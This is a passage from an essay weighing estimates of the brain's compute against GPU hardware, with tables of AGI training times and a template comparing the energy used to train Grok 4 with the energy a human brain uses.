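In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes a similar-sounding guess, that one gaming card might be enough to train and run AGI, but he argues for it in much more detail. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he starts from Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second and lowers the upper end to 10^14. He regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what AGI requires. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

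He also estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, far less than its number of synapses suggests. And he thinks programmers who understood the algorithm could replace some brain circuits with code that needs much less computation. For example, a program could calculate a sine wave to imitate a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

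Even if he is right about the hardware, training on a single card could take years. The table lists how long each chip, running at full speed, would need to match twenty years of brain computation.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | One RTX 4090 | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.4 years | 0.2 years |
| 10^14 | 24 years | 2 years |
| 10^15 | 240 years | 20 years |
| 10^17 | 24,000 years | 2,000 years |

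If training took a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, in line with Byrnes's other guess, one RTX 4090 would need about eight years. About 32 cards could finish in three months if the work divides well among them. Tens of thousands of people could still afford that, so his worry about regulation still holds after the correction.

The more serious objection is that FLOP/s may be the wrong measure of the hardware. A commenter on his earlier essay accepts the figure of 10^14 synaptic events a second but points out that only a few synapses are active at any moment. Graphics cards reach their rated speeds on large, regular blocks of arithmetic. Another essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, estimates that over thirty years a brain performs the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP and moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes to and from memory. It adds that graphics chips can move only one byte for every 100 to 1,000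 operations they perform. If a brain-like program needed one byte from memory for every operation, a chip that matched the brain's FLOP/s would run 100 to 1,000 times too slowly, and twenty years of learning would take 2,000 to 20,000 years.

Byrnes's low estimate of stored information is only a partial answer. It suggests that the program would fit in a card's memory, but it doesn't determine the memory traffic, because a program can read a small store many times a second. His claim is still a guess about an algorithm that nobody has found. He supports it with an account of what the brain computes, and comparing a chip's FLOP/s with the brain's does very little to test it.

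### A template

Anyone who publishes a comparison can prevent most of these misunderstandings by answering the six questions alongside the figures. The entries here compare the energy used to train Grok 4 with the energy a brain uses.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Learners | A twenty-year-old person and xAI's Grok 4 |
| Skill | Broad knowledge and reasoning, only loosely matched |
| Phase | Training |
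| Resource | Total energy, in watt-hours |
| Starting point | Birth and random parameters, leaving out evolution and xAI's experiments |
| Encoding of data | Not relevant to energy |
| Copies | One person and one model, with no amortization |
| Person's figure | 20 watts × 20 years = 3.5 MWh, for the brain alone |
| Machine's figure | 310 GWh, including cooling and other hardware |
| Ratio | 88,000 in the person's favour |
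| Range | 8,500 to 88,000, with the low end counting the whole body and using a lower estimate for Grok 4 |
| Weakest figure | Grok 4's chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements |
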